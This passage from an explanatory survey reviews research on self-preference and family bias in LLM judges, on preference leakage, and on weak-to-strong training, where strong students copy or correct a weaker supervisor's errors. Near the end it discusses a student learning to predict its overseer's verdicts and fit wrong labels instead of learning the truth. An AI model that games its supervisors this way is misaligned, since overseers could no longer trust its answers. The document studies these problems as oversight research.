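The more accurate models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were usually correct. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time on mathematics problems and 73% of the time on exam questions.

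Both results can be true because a strong model is seldom wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another answer in 100 pairs, and exactly one answer in each pair is right. Its own answer is right in 90 pairs, and it chooses that answer in 88 of them. In the other 10 pairs, it chooses its own wrong answer 8 times. The judge is therefore correct in 92% of the 96 pairs where it chooses its own answer, but it also chooses its own answer 80% of the time when that answer is wrong.

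Chen and colleagues also found that the stronger judges were generally more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong, though the trend was weaker in programming. Having judges reason at length before giving a verdict reduced these mistakes.

None of this shows that the judges were favouring themselves. A model that gets a problem wrong has usually produced an argument it cannot fault, and it may find the same argument convincing when another model makes it.

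### How much remains against a proper baseline

In January 2026, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. They took the cases in which a judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right. They then replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model, keeping the question and the right answer the same. The judge has no answer of its own in the second comparison, so any preference for the wrong answer must have another cause:

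excess self-preference = P(judge chooses its own wrong answer) − P(judge chooses another model's wrong answer)

Here are four of their results. The middle column follows from the other two by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Chose its own wrong answer | Chose another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | 20 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65% | 42% | 23 points |
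| Gemma 2 27B, exam questions | 43% | 42% | 1 point |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47% | 70% | −23 points |

Gemma chose its own wrong answers 43% of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers at almost the same rate, because it was a poor judge of questions it could not answer. On the summaries, where "wrong" means that GPT-5 rated the summary as the worse of the two, GPT-4 judged its own work more harshly than other models'.

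Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen. Across 37,448 comparisons, it removed about 90% of the self-preference that the original methods had measured. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

The 10% figure is easy to misread because judges with a negative excess offset those with a positive one in the averages. On mathematics, the average reduction was 99%, yet Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points. That result rests on only 20 problems that the model got wrong, but the pattern was similar on the exam questions, where the excess for Qwen2.5 models rose steadily with size, from 3 points for the smallest to 19 for the largest. The earlier studies exaggerated self-preference in general, but some of the most capable judges they tested do seem to have it.

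The judge's mistakes about which answer is correct could still explain part of the excess. If the judge mistakes C for the correct answer, it will choose its own C more readily than another model's B, although both are wrong. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were consistent with the main analysis, though less precise. This is the best evidence among these studies that some judges favour their own answers for a reason other than mistaking them for correct ones.

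Showing that a judge favours its own outputs does not explain why. Two models can reach the same wrong answer in different words, and the judge may favour its own version because the wording is more familiar.

The results also cast doubt on reasoning as a remedy. When judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict, the excess over the baseline fell for some and rose for others, including several Qwen models. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning can make a judge better at spotting wrong answers in general, but this may not make it fairer to other models.

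Results on open-ended tasks depend on who decides which response is better. Roytburg and colleagues reused responses from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a study of self-preference on such tasks, and used the majority vote of three other language models as the ground truth. Those models' preferences could make a judge seem more or less biased than it is.

### Responses of equal quality

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only responses that are equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score responses from 20 other models on a ten-point scale. They treated two responses as equally good if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point. Human experts agreed with these classifications 80% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

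Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equally good ones, in both orders. A choice counted only if the model chose its own response both times. The researchers subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given response in both orders when other models had written both responses.

| Judge | Chose its own | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
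| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1% | 1% | 0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses, and three showed no clear bias. A score of zero does not always mean that the judge is fair. The small Llama model almost never chose the same response when the order was swapped, so it had few consistent preferences to measure.

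The baseline counts both responses in each pair as possible choices, so it equals half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts. This corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order of the responses, but not for stylistic preferences, a weakness that affects the other scores too. A judge that favours long responses and writes them itself will get a high score, even if it treats other models' long responses the same way.

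The negative scores could also arise if GPT-5 and Gemini overrate Claude's style. Some of Claude's supposedly equal responses would then be worse, and a fair judge would reject them. Yang and colleagues have good evidence that judges differ widely in how they treat their own responses, but less evidence about why.

### What happens when the judge is told who wrote the answer

Models in these tests usually compare anonymous text. In practice, the judge's context may show who wrote the text, for example when a model revises a draft from earlier in the same conversation.

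Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of telling a judge whose output it is rating from the effect of the writing itself. They gave ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients. Each model repeatedly chose 20 that would make a good story. All ten models then rated the selections on a seven-point scale. Since the models wrote none of the sentences, a judge could not recognize its own selections by their wording.

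Without labels, seven of the ten models rated their own selections higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference among the eight judges that made real distinctions between selections. The other two gave almost everything similar scores.

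The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, and labelled each one as the judge's own work or another model's. Half of the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, whether or not the label was true. The actual source of the selection had no detectable effect.

All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as the work of others. Six raised scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, while GPT-5.5 only lowered them.

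A second test used research proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score, so the direction of the effect depends on what the judge is rating. In Panickssery's experiments, swapping the labels also reversed the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on one set of news summaries, but made no clear difference on the other set.

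Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled results count against the familiarity explanation, because each model's selections followed a recognizable pattern. In 51% of cases, a simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection. But a given sentence was equally familiar to a judge whichever model had chosen it. If familiarity works through wording, the experiment removed any familiarity advantage for a judge's own selections, and the explanation predicts the observed absence of self-preference.

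Removing names and labels is therefore an easy precaution against an effect that these experiments measured directly. It does not change the wording of the text.

### Judges and their model families

If judges favour familiar wording, they should also favour the outputs of related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models. Judges from every family compared responses from every pair of families, but no judge evaluated its own outputs.

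Comparing how different judges rate the same responses is a better measure of favouritism than checking whether one judge prefers its own family's responses to others, because that preference also depends on the quality of the responses. By the second measure, the Qwen judge favoured Qwen responses by 16 points and the Yi judge did not favour Yi at all. But the other judges also preferred Qwen's responses, which were the strongest, and rated Yi's the lowest.

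| Family that wrote the responses | Win rate from its own family's judge | Average win rate from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |

The Llama difference reflects rounding. All four model families scored higher when the judge came from the same family, and the Qwen and Yi judges were equally biased. The average gain was 6.7 points, enough to reorder closely ranked models on a leaderboard. Adjusting for human ratings of the responses did not reduce the effect.

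Text from a judge's own family was about twice as easy for it to predict, token by token, as text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this familiarity to their statistical model, the family effect shrank by 61%. This fits the familiarity explanation but does not prove it, because anything else that related models share would also tend to vary with familiarity.

Giving the judge a rubric, a list of stated criteria, does not necessarily remove the problem. Awuni and colleagues cite Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), who found the same kind of family preference when judges graded responses against a rubric.

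A similar pattern appears in models that describe images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models write captions for 4,500 images and then score the captions. After adjusting for how generous each judge was and how highly the other judges rated each model's captions, they found that all 12 models favoured their own captions. Some models from the LLaVA family also favoured one another's. Koyama and colleagues suggest that reused components and overlapping instruction-tuning data may be responsible, but their experiment did not vary either.

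### Judges and models that make similar mistakes

*Affinity bias* is a broader form of self-preference in which a judge favours the outputs of any model whose mistakes resemble its own, whether or not the two are related. Goel and colleagues tested for it using nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions.

Each model first answered every question as multiple choice, which gave its accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge. It then answered the same questions in free text, and the judges marked those answers right or wrong without a reference answer.

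Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. It therefore ranked the small Qwen model higher, even though that model did worse on the multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 41% to the Llama model's 51%.

Across all the models, a judge's scores rose with a model's similarity to the judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of that correlation could come from accuracy, because capable judges tend to resemble other capable models. The *partial correlation*, which removes the part of the relationship that accuracy can account for, ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for three other judges, and was statistically significant for all nine.

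So similarity between judge and model predicts generous scores even among models of similar accuracy. This result could appear even if the judge had no preference for answers that resemble its own, although the name "affinity bias" suggests such a preference. In the worked example, judge B gave model A a higher score than a judge with unrelated errors did, only because B shared A's mistakes.

The statistical adjustment has limits too. It assumes that scores rise linearly with accuracy, and it uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions to adjust scores for free-text answers, so a model that does unusually well without answer options would look overrated. The 39 models are also not fully independent, since many come from the same few families.

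The cause of a judge's bias matters for choosing a remedy, though it may not matter much to someone who only wants to know whether the scores are trustworthy. Rewriting answers in a neutral style could remove a preference for familiar wording, but not a bias that comes from errors the judge shares with the model it is grading. An experiment could separate these two causes by having judges grade the same wrong claim in several models' styles, and different wrong claims in the same style.

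### When the judge's relative wrote the training data

A judge can also be related to a model through the model's training data. Suppose a developer uses GPT-4o to write training examples for a new model, then uses GPT-4o to grade the result. The new model has learned GPT-4o's tendencies, and the judge may reward them. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gave this problem its name.

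In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts. Each set of responses was used to train a separate copy of a small model that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The three large models then judged the resulting small models against each other.

The *preference leakage score* compares a student's win rate under the judge that taught it with its average win rate under both judges:

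score = (win rate from its teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

The score is this figure averaged over the two students in each contest. If each student wins 60% of contests when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model judges, the score is 20%.

With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. A second student model gave similar results. A score of zero means only that the two judges agreed, so GPT-4o and Llama might have had the same preferences and favoured the same student.

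The effect weakened as the connection between the judge and the writer of the training data became more distant.

| Connection between judge and data writer | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family, closely related versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions | 2.8% |

The score also rose as the model related to the judge wrote a larger share of the training data, with no clear threshold below which the problem disappeared. The score was only 5.2% when the student was trained on the large model's choices between responses rather than on its writing.

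When asked which responses came from their own students, the judges did no better than guessing. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written a response was right 82% of the time. The writing therefore carried traces of its source that influenced the judges, even though they could not identify the source. This counts against the idea that a judge must recognize text as its own to favour it.

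Some of these traces are stylistic. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses to remove stylistic habits while keeping the meaning, the score for the GPT and Gemini judges fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. For Llama and Gemini it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and larger on writing and programming.

Outsiders have difficulty ruling out preference leakage because developers rarely say in detail which models wrote their training data. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is more informative than most, and any of the GPT-5 models it lists would be a related judge. The small effect for older versions suggests that relatedness may fade between generations, but that result comes from one pair of model families.

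### Reducing the bias and testing for it

Telling a judge to be fair does little to reduce this bias. Li and colleagues compared several remedies on responses that people had already rated, with GPT-4 judging models trained on its outputs. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related model's response than an unrelated one's. The difference was initially 17.8 points, and 18.3 after a change to the prompt. Paraphrasing the responses did not help either, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the difference only to 15.6 points. Adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of human-rated examples reduced it to 7.3.

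Yang and colleagues had the judge compare two responses on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the response that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% among the models with the strongest biases. In their baseline, the judge scored each response separately, so the improvement may come partly from presenting the two responses side by side.

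Researchers can also mask an author's style to correct a self-preference that the judge does not have. Mahbub and Feng tried to reduce self-preference by replacing words and paraphrasing answers to reading-comprehension questions. When Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the study against the new baseline, two of the three judges had no self-preference.

Outside researchers produced the figures here for commercial judges such as Claude and GPT-5.5, using general-purpose prompts. A developer can test more precisely whether its grader scores its models too leniently, because it knows which models are related and has the grader's actual instructions.

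A developer could test a grader for favouritism by collecting wrong answers from its own models and from unrelated ones, matching the two groups so that they contain the same mistakes, removing any model names and comparing how often the grader passes each group. A higher pass rate for the developer's own models would point to favouritism based on style or familiarity. If the grader passed most of the answers in both groups at equal rates, it would show no favouritism but would still be missing most of the errors.

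## What a strong model learns from a weak model's mistakes

In weak-to-strong training, nothing marks which of the supervisor's labels are wrong, so the student may learn the pattern behind the mistakes and repeat it on new questions. The student ends up more accurate than its supervisor only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

Suppose a supervisor answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no test questions correctly, and its trained student answers the same questions as follows.

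| | Student agrees with supervisor | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 66 | 4 |
| Supervisor wrong | 18 | 12 |

The student is right on 66 + 12 = 78 questions. It gains 8 points over its supervisor because it corrects 12 of the supervisor's errors but gets 4 of the supervisor's right answers wrong. Another supervisor with the same 70% accuracy could produce a much better or worse student, depending on how easily the student can learn the pattern in that supervisor's errors.

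### How far students copy their supervisors

Training pushes the student to reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, but what the student learned in pretraining often favours the right answer. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should make the student imitate the weak model perfectly and gain nothing over it. Their students trained on limited data, making one to five passes over it.

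Students agreed with their supervisors at a consistently high rate, in many cases noticeably higher than the supervisors' accuracy. In the example above, agreement is 84%, while a student that answered everything correctly would agree on only 70%. The student must therefore give some of the same wrong answers as its supervisor. It may not have copied all of them, because it would get some questions wrong even after training on correct labels, and two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. The ceiling model is trained on correct labels, so the errors it shares with the supervisor are a baseline for how many the student would have shared anyway.

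Changes in accuracy during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen the whole training set once. It could not have been memorizing repeated examples, so it must have been learning something general about how the supervisor goes wrong. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 15 percentage points. But finding the peak requires correct answers, and using the weak labels to choose when to stop captured only about a third of the benefit.

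Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This surprised Burns and colleagues because a larger model has more capacity to imitate, and the training objective was the same. They suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data.

Students that copied their supervisors less did not always recover more of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, larger students also agreed less with their supervisors, but for a given supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew. Some large models played worse after training on a much weaker supervisor's moves than they had without any fine-tuning.

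### Equal error rates, different students

To see how the type of error matters, Burns and colleagues built supervisors whose errors they could control. The experiment used SciQ, a set of science questions, and ran as follows:

1. They recorded the internal activations of a mid-sized GPT-4-family model on each question. Each activation is a number, which can serve as a feature for a simple classifier.
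2. They trained weak supervisors on 10,000 correctly labelled examples. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that saw only the first 10, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 features. The supervisors' accuracies ranged from about 58% to 85%.
3. Each supervisor labelled another 13,000 examples.
4. They trained a student on those labels. The student was the same kind of classifier but saw all the features.

The student could reproduce any of these supervisors exactly by ignoring the features the supervisor lacked. It very nearly did so, and gained little.

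The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct answers and flipped a random selection of them to match the supervisor's error rate. No feature could predict which labels were wrong. This time, the student became far more accurate than its labels.

A simple example shows why the difference is so large. A supervisor labels 1,000 similar questions, all with the answer "yes", and gets 700 right. If the 300 errors are scattered at random, most of the examples similar to any given question are labeled "yes", and a student that learns the majority answer gets all 1,000 right. If the 300 errors are exactly the questions that mention acids, the student can learn to answer "no" whenever a question mentions an acid, and so repeat all 300 errors.

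A third version combined the two by randomly flipping some of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it removed the added noise but kept the original errors. This helps explain why adding random noise to weak labels, a remedy the researchers tried elsewhere, did not produce better students even though it made the labels harder for strong models to imitate.

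Another set of experiments used full fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks and varied which examples were mislabeled, keeping the error rate equal to the weak model's. One set of labels was wrong on the longest prompts, another on the shortest, and others on the questions where the ceiling model was least certain or most confidently right. PGR varied widely across these sets. When the errors followed prompt length, students learned the pattern quickly. Students trained on a real weak model's labels often improved for a while before starting to learn its errors, and those trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training.

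How well a supervisor trains a student therefore depends on more than its accuracy. Suppose one supervisor always wrongly calls pale laurel safe for dogs, and another makes as many mistakes but spreads them over unrelated plants. A student that knows botany may be able to correct the second supervisor's mistakes, but it can easily learn the first supervisor's mistake, which follows a consistent rule about one plant.

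### Training a student to trust its own answers

Burns and colleagues designed the *confidence loss* to make a student less likely to copy errors. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce, here the mismatch between the student's prediction and a target. Plain training uses the supervisor's probability as the target. The confidence loss mixes in the student's current answer:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer

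The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The weight α starts at zero, so the student first learns what the task is. The weight then rises over the first fifth of training to 0.5, or 0.75 for the largest students.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 20%, but the student favours "yes". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. The confidence loss therefore pulls the student towards 80%, rather than towards 20% as plain training would.

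The change raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Students agreed with their supervisors less, mainly on questions the supervisors got wrong. Stopping training at the best point, as judged by correct answers, also helped less than before, adding about 5 points. This is another sign that the students were learning fewer of their supervisors' errors.

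The method assumes that the student is more likely to be right when it disagrees with the supervisor. If the supervisor assigns 80% probability to the correct answer, "yes", and the student predicts "no", the target for "yes" is only 0.20, and training strengthens the student's mistake. Smaller students did slightly worse with the confidence loss than without it. And if supervisor and student both wrongly learned in pretraining that pale laurel is safe, both parts of the target are "safe", and changing α can't correct the error.

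The version that Burns and colleagues used also does not carry over directly to essays or code. It sets the cut-off between "yes" and "no" so that exactly half of each batch of examples counts as "yes". This works because they had balanced their datasets, and they consider it feasible only for tasks with few possible labels.

### Whether dissimilar supervisors teach more

If a strong model cannot correct the errors it shares with its weak supervisor, it should gain more from a supervisor whose errors differ from its own. Goel and colleagues tested this with four weak models of 1 to 3 billion parameters and three strong models of 7 to 9 billion. They trained all 12 pairs on each of 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss. Before this training, they measured the CAPA similarity between the fine-tuned supervisor and the strong model.

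The more similar the supervisor and student were, the less the student improved, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the models. A supervisor that is much more accurate than the untrained student makes different errors and can also teach it more. After adjusting for the accuracy gap, the correlation was −0.35, still statistically significant. Similarity accounted for 72% of the variation in gains before the adjustment and about 12% of the remaining variation after it.

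The averages show what "gain" means here.

| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling model, trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Questions that the supervisor or the ceiling model gets right | 89.2% |

The "weak" supervisor started out more accurate than the strong student because it had already trained on correct answers for the task. Goel and colleagues measured the student's improvement from its own starting accuracy, so a student that merely copied its supervisor would have gained 4.1 points. The correlation between similarity and improvement therefore partly reflects ordinary teaching, in which the supervisor is right where the student was wrong, and only partly reflects the student surpassing its supervisor. Relative to the supervisor's accuracy, the student gained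 3.3 of a possible 7.1 points, a PGR of about 46%.

CAPA's dependence on confidence may also contribute to the pattern. A strong model that has not yet trained on a task may be unsure of its answers. It would then score as dissimilar from the supervisor and also have plenty of room to improve. Goel and colleagues say they have shown a correlation and not a cause. To establish a cause, researchers would need a way to make a model less similar without making it less capable.

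#### Elicited knowledge and added knowledge

Burns and colleagues attributed weak-to-strong gains to *elicitation*, in which the weak supervisor's labels draw out knowledge the strong student already has. Goel and colleagues asked whether the student also gains knowledge that only the supervisor has. They divided the test questions into four groups by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model each answered correctly, then measured the student's accuracy in each group.

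The student's scores on two of the groups separate what it already knew from what it learned from the supervisor. On questions that only the ceiling model got right, the student scored 71.9%. The supervisor's answers to these were wrong, so the student must have drawn on its own knowledge. On questions that only the supervisor got right, the student scored 42.2%, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor.

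Based on the averages in the table, the ceiling model was right and the supervisor wrong on about 10% of questions, while only the supervisor was right on about 3%. Elicitation therefore accounts for roughly 7 points of the student's accuracy, and knowledge from the supervisor for just over 1 point.

Even that small share may be too high. Two training runs of the same model give different answers to some close questions, and on a yes-or-no task a student that disagrees with the ceiling model's wrong answer is automatically right. So the 42.2% is an upper limit on what the student learned from its supervisor in that group. The last row of the table is still a useful correction to PGR. A student could do better than the "ceiling", because a weak supervisor may be right on some questions that the strong model gets wrong.

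### Disagreement as a measure of improvement

In some conditions, the amount by which a student fails to fit its supervisor's labels guarantees an equal improvement over that supervisor. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved this for tasks with numerical answers, where error is the average squared distance from the truth. They call the average squared distance between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's the *misfit*. Their theorem is

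student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The gain is thus at least as large as the misfit. The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The functions that the student could learn can be pictured as points on a flat surface. The truth is also on the surface, and the supervisor is above it. Training moves the student to the point directly below the supervisor, which is the nearest point on the surface. The supervisor, the student and the truth then form a right-angled triangle. If the supervisor is 5 units from the truth and 3 from the student, the student is 4 units from the truth. In squared distances, the supervisor's error is 25 and the student's is 16, so the gain is 9, which equals the misfit.

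The picture also explains the SciQ experiment. A supervisor that uses a subset of the student's features is already on the surface, so the student matches it exactly, the misfit is zero, and the student gains nothing. Random errors move the labels off the surface in directions the student cannot fit, so training removes those errors.

The theorem assumes that the student can represent the truth. In the table of 100 questions at the start of this section, the student disagrees with its supervisor on 16 but gains only 8 points, because it corrects 12 wrong answers and replaces 4 right answers with wrong ones. A student that cannot represent the truth may disagree for bad reasons as well as good ones. Charikar and colleagues prove a second version, with extra error terms, that allows for limited data and a student slightly unable to represent the truth.

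The set of functions the student can learn must also be convex, meaning that it contains every blend of any two of its functions. This holds when developers train only a network's last layer but not, in general, when they train the whole network. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification with the usual training loss. They also relax the convexity requirement by letting the student blend several strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

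Developers can calculate misfit without an answer key, so it is attractive as a warning sign. In experiments by Charikar and colleagues, misfit closely matched the actual gain. However, a student can still have a high error when misfit is large. If a supervisor has an error of 100 and a misfit of 60, the student is guaranteed a large gain, but its error only falls to 40, well above the 16 in the earlier example. To choose between supervisors, a developer also needs to estimate each one's error, which takes some correct answers.

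#### Different representations

The misfit result starts from a student that has finished training. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, ask which pairs of models should do well in the first place. They treat fine-tuning as fitting a straight-line relationship to a limited number of features, d_w for the supervisor and d_s for the student. The supervisor learns from n noisy labels, then labels N new examples for the student. Apart from a common factor for the noise, the errors due to chance are

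supervisor: d_w / n

student: overlap / n + (d_s / N) × (d_w − overlap) / n

The *overlap* measures how much the two models' feature spaces coincide. The student inherits the supervisor's chance errors in full where the two models use the same features, but elsewhere those errors act like random noise and average out as the student trains on more examples.

Suppose the supervisor learned from 1,000 labels using 100 features, and the student learns from 5,000 of the supervisor's labels using 50 features. The supervisor's chance error is 0.100.

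| Overlap | Student's chance error |
|---|---|
| 50 (the most possible) | 0.051 |
| 20 | 0.021 |
| 0 | 0.001 |

Even with the greatest possible overlap the student halves the error, because it needs fewer features for the task. Less overlap helps it further.

Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make from a photograph. The supervisor uses the shape of the body, while the student uses the logo. If the supervisor misjudges some body shapes because it saw too few examples, those mistakes are almost unrelated to the logos. So the student sees each make's logo with mostly correct labels and a few wrong ones.

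The formula covers only errors that come from noise in the supervisor's own training labels, not falsehoods that both models learned from web text. It also assumes that both models have features good enough for the task.

### What pretraining contributes

Weak supervision can elicit only capabilities that the strong model already has. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved at intervals during pretraining) from two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to surpass their supervisors. The ability to do so emerged later in pretraining, in what the paper describes as a phase transition.

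Their mathematical model gives a reason. On a task with no simple trend to follow, a large model that starts from random parameters learns almost nothing, even from correct labels, so it does worse than a supervisor that has learned something. Pretraining moves the model close enough to the right solution for training to take over. Within that region, the pull of weak labels towards the truth is at least

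μ × distance² − φ × distance

Here distance is how far the student is from the truth, μ is how strongly correct labels would pull it there, and φ limits how far the supervisor's errors can deflect it. The supervisor's labels are guaranteed to pull the student towards the truth only while the distance is greater than φ/μ. The student improves quickly at first and then levels off. Doubling the systematic error in the labels doubles the distance at which the guarantee ends.

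Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when pretraining had made concepts *linearly represented*, so that a simple classifier could detect them in the model's activations. Burns and colleagues had found that a simple classifier trained on correct answers scored 72% on average when applied to a base model's activations, and 78% after the model had trained on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers reached 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to find in the model's activations, even where the model's own answers were still wrong.

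#### When more training undoes the gain

Theorists disagree about how much of the student's advantage comes from its superior knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) sorts earlier explanations by the advantage they give the student: greater capacity, a stricter limit on how closely it fits the labels, or training that stops before it has absorbed the supervisor's errors.

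*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that whether a student outperforms its teacher can depend on when training stops. The student is an infinitely wide network that learns from a narrower one. If trained indefinitely, it reproduces its teacher, including the teacher's errors. Stopping early enough can bring the student's error well below the teacher's, but not below the square of the teacher's error. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could at best produce a student with an error of 0.01.

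The best stopping time depends on the task. The student learns the simple parts of the answer before the complex ones, so no single stopping time may suit both parts of a task. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) finds the same rise and fall in a different kind of network when data is plentiful. The student corrects labels early on, but further training can make it worse.

These results are compatible with the finding that larger students copy less. Burns and colleagues trained briefly on limited data, while the infinitely wide student has unlimited examples and, unless training is stopped early, unlimited time. How little a model copies in a short run is therefore weak evidence of how much it would copy in a long one.

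Other theoretical work suggests that the part of a supervisor's error that a student can remove is noise. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the student as a filter that removes the random variation left over from the supervisor's training. It treats a mismatch between the two models' features as a separate source of error.

### Supervisors labelling unfamiliar data

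In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor labels the same kind of data that it trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) had the supervisor label a different kind of data. A weak image classifier trained on ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 types of corruption, the strong model trained on those labels was less accurate than the weak classifier.

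A supervisor may be confidently wrong on unfamiliar data. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that confidently wrong weak labels can stop a student from learning properly in such cases. Discarding the labels that the supervisor is unsure about would not remove these errors. Burns and colleagues tried keeping only the most confident labels on familiar data, where their supervisors' confidence was a good guide to accuracy. Even there, it helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping at 70–80%.

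Jeon and colleagues propose using several weak supervisors and learning how much weight to give each. Their method, RAVEN, first trains the student on examples that all the supervisors label alike. It then alternates between updating the student and updating the supervisors' weights. In most cases the most accurate supervisor ended up with the largest weight, although training included no information about which one that was. RAVEN beat the best alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data.

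RAVEN's opening stage assumes that supervisors who agree are usually right. The supervisors in its experiments mostly differed only in random seed, though some tests also varied the architecture or the training data. But models with different seeds can share weaknesses, as Eisenstein and colleagues found with reward models. If all the supervisors mislabeled an example in the same way, RAVEN would treat it as easy and train the strong model on the wrong label first.

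### When the student can predict its supervisor

A student could also surpass its supervisor less often if it can easily represent the supervisor's errors, and so copy them. *Imitation saliency* is how easily it can do this. It was low in the main experiments of Burns and colleagues, because nothing in a large model's pretraining had specifically taught it the errors a small model makes.

To test the opposite extreme, they added the weak model's label to every prompt and asked the student what it thought. The accuracy of the training labels and the student's pretraining were unchanged, but the student could now match every label by copying it from the prompt.

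| Average PGR | Original tasks | Weak label shown in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 20% | 0.2% |
| Confidence loss | about 80% | 4.6% |

Almost all of the benefit disappeared. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the average was 4.6%, plus or minus about 11 points. The loss depends on the student forming its own answer while α is small, but in this test the easiest thing to learn at that stage is to repeat the prompt.

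The test is artificial because real supervisors don't write their verdicts into the question. But a strong student might be able to predict the verdict from what it has learned about the supervisor. It could then fit the labels either by answering the question correctly or by predicting the supervisor's verdict. Both methods fit the labels when the supervisor is right, but only the second also fits the wrong labels, so training favours it. Whether future models will be able to predict human reviewers' verdicts this well is one of the main uncertainties about the experiments.

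### Traits that pass through unrelated data

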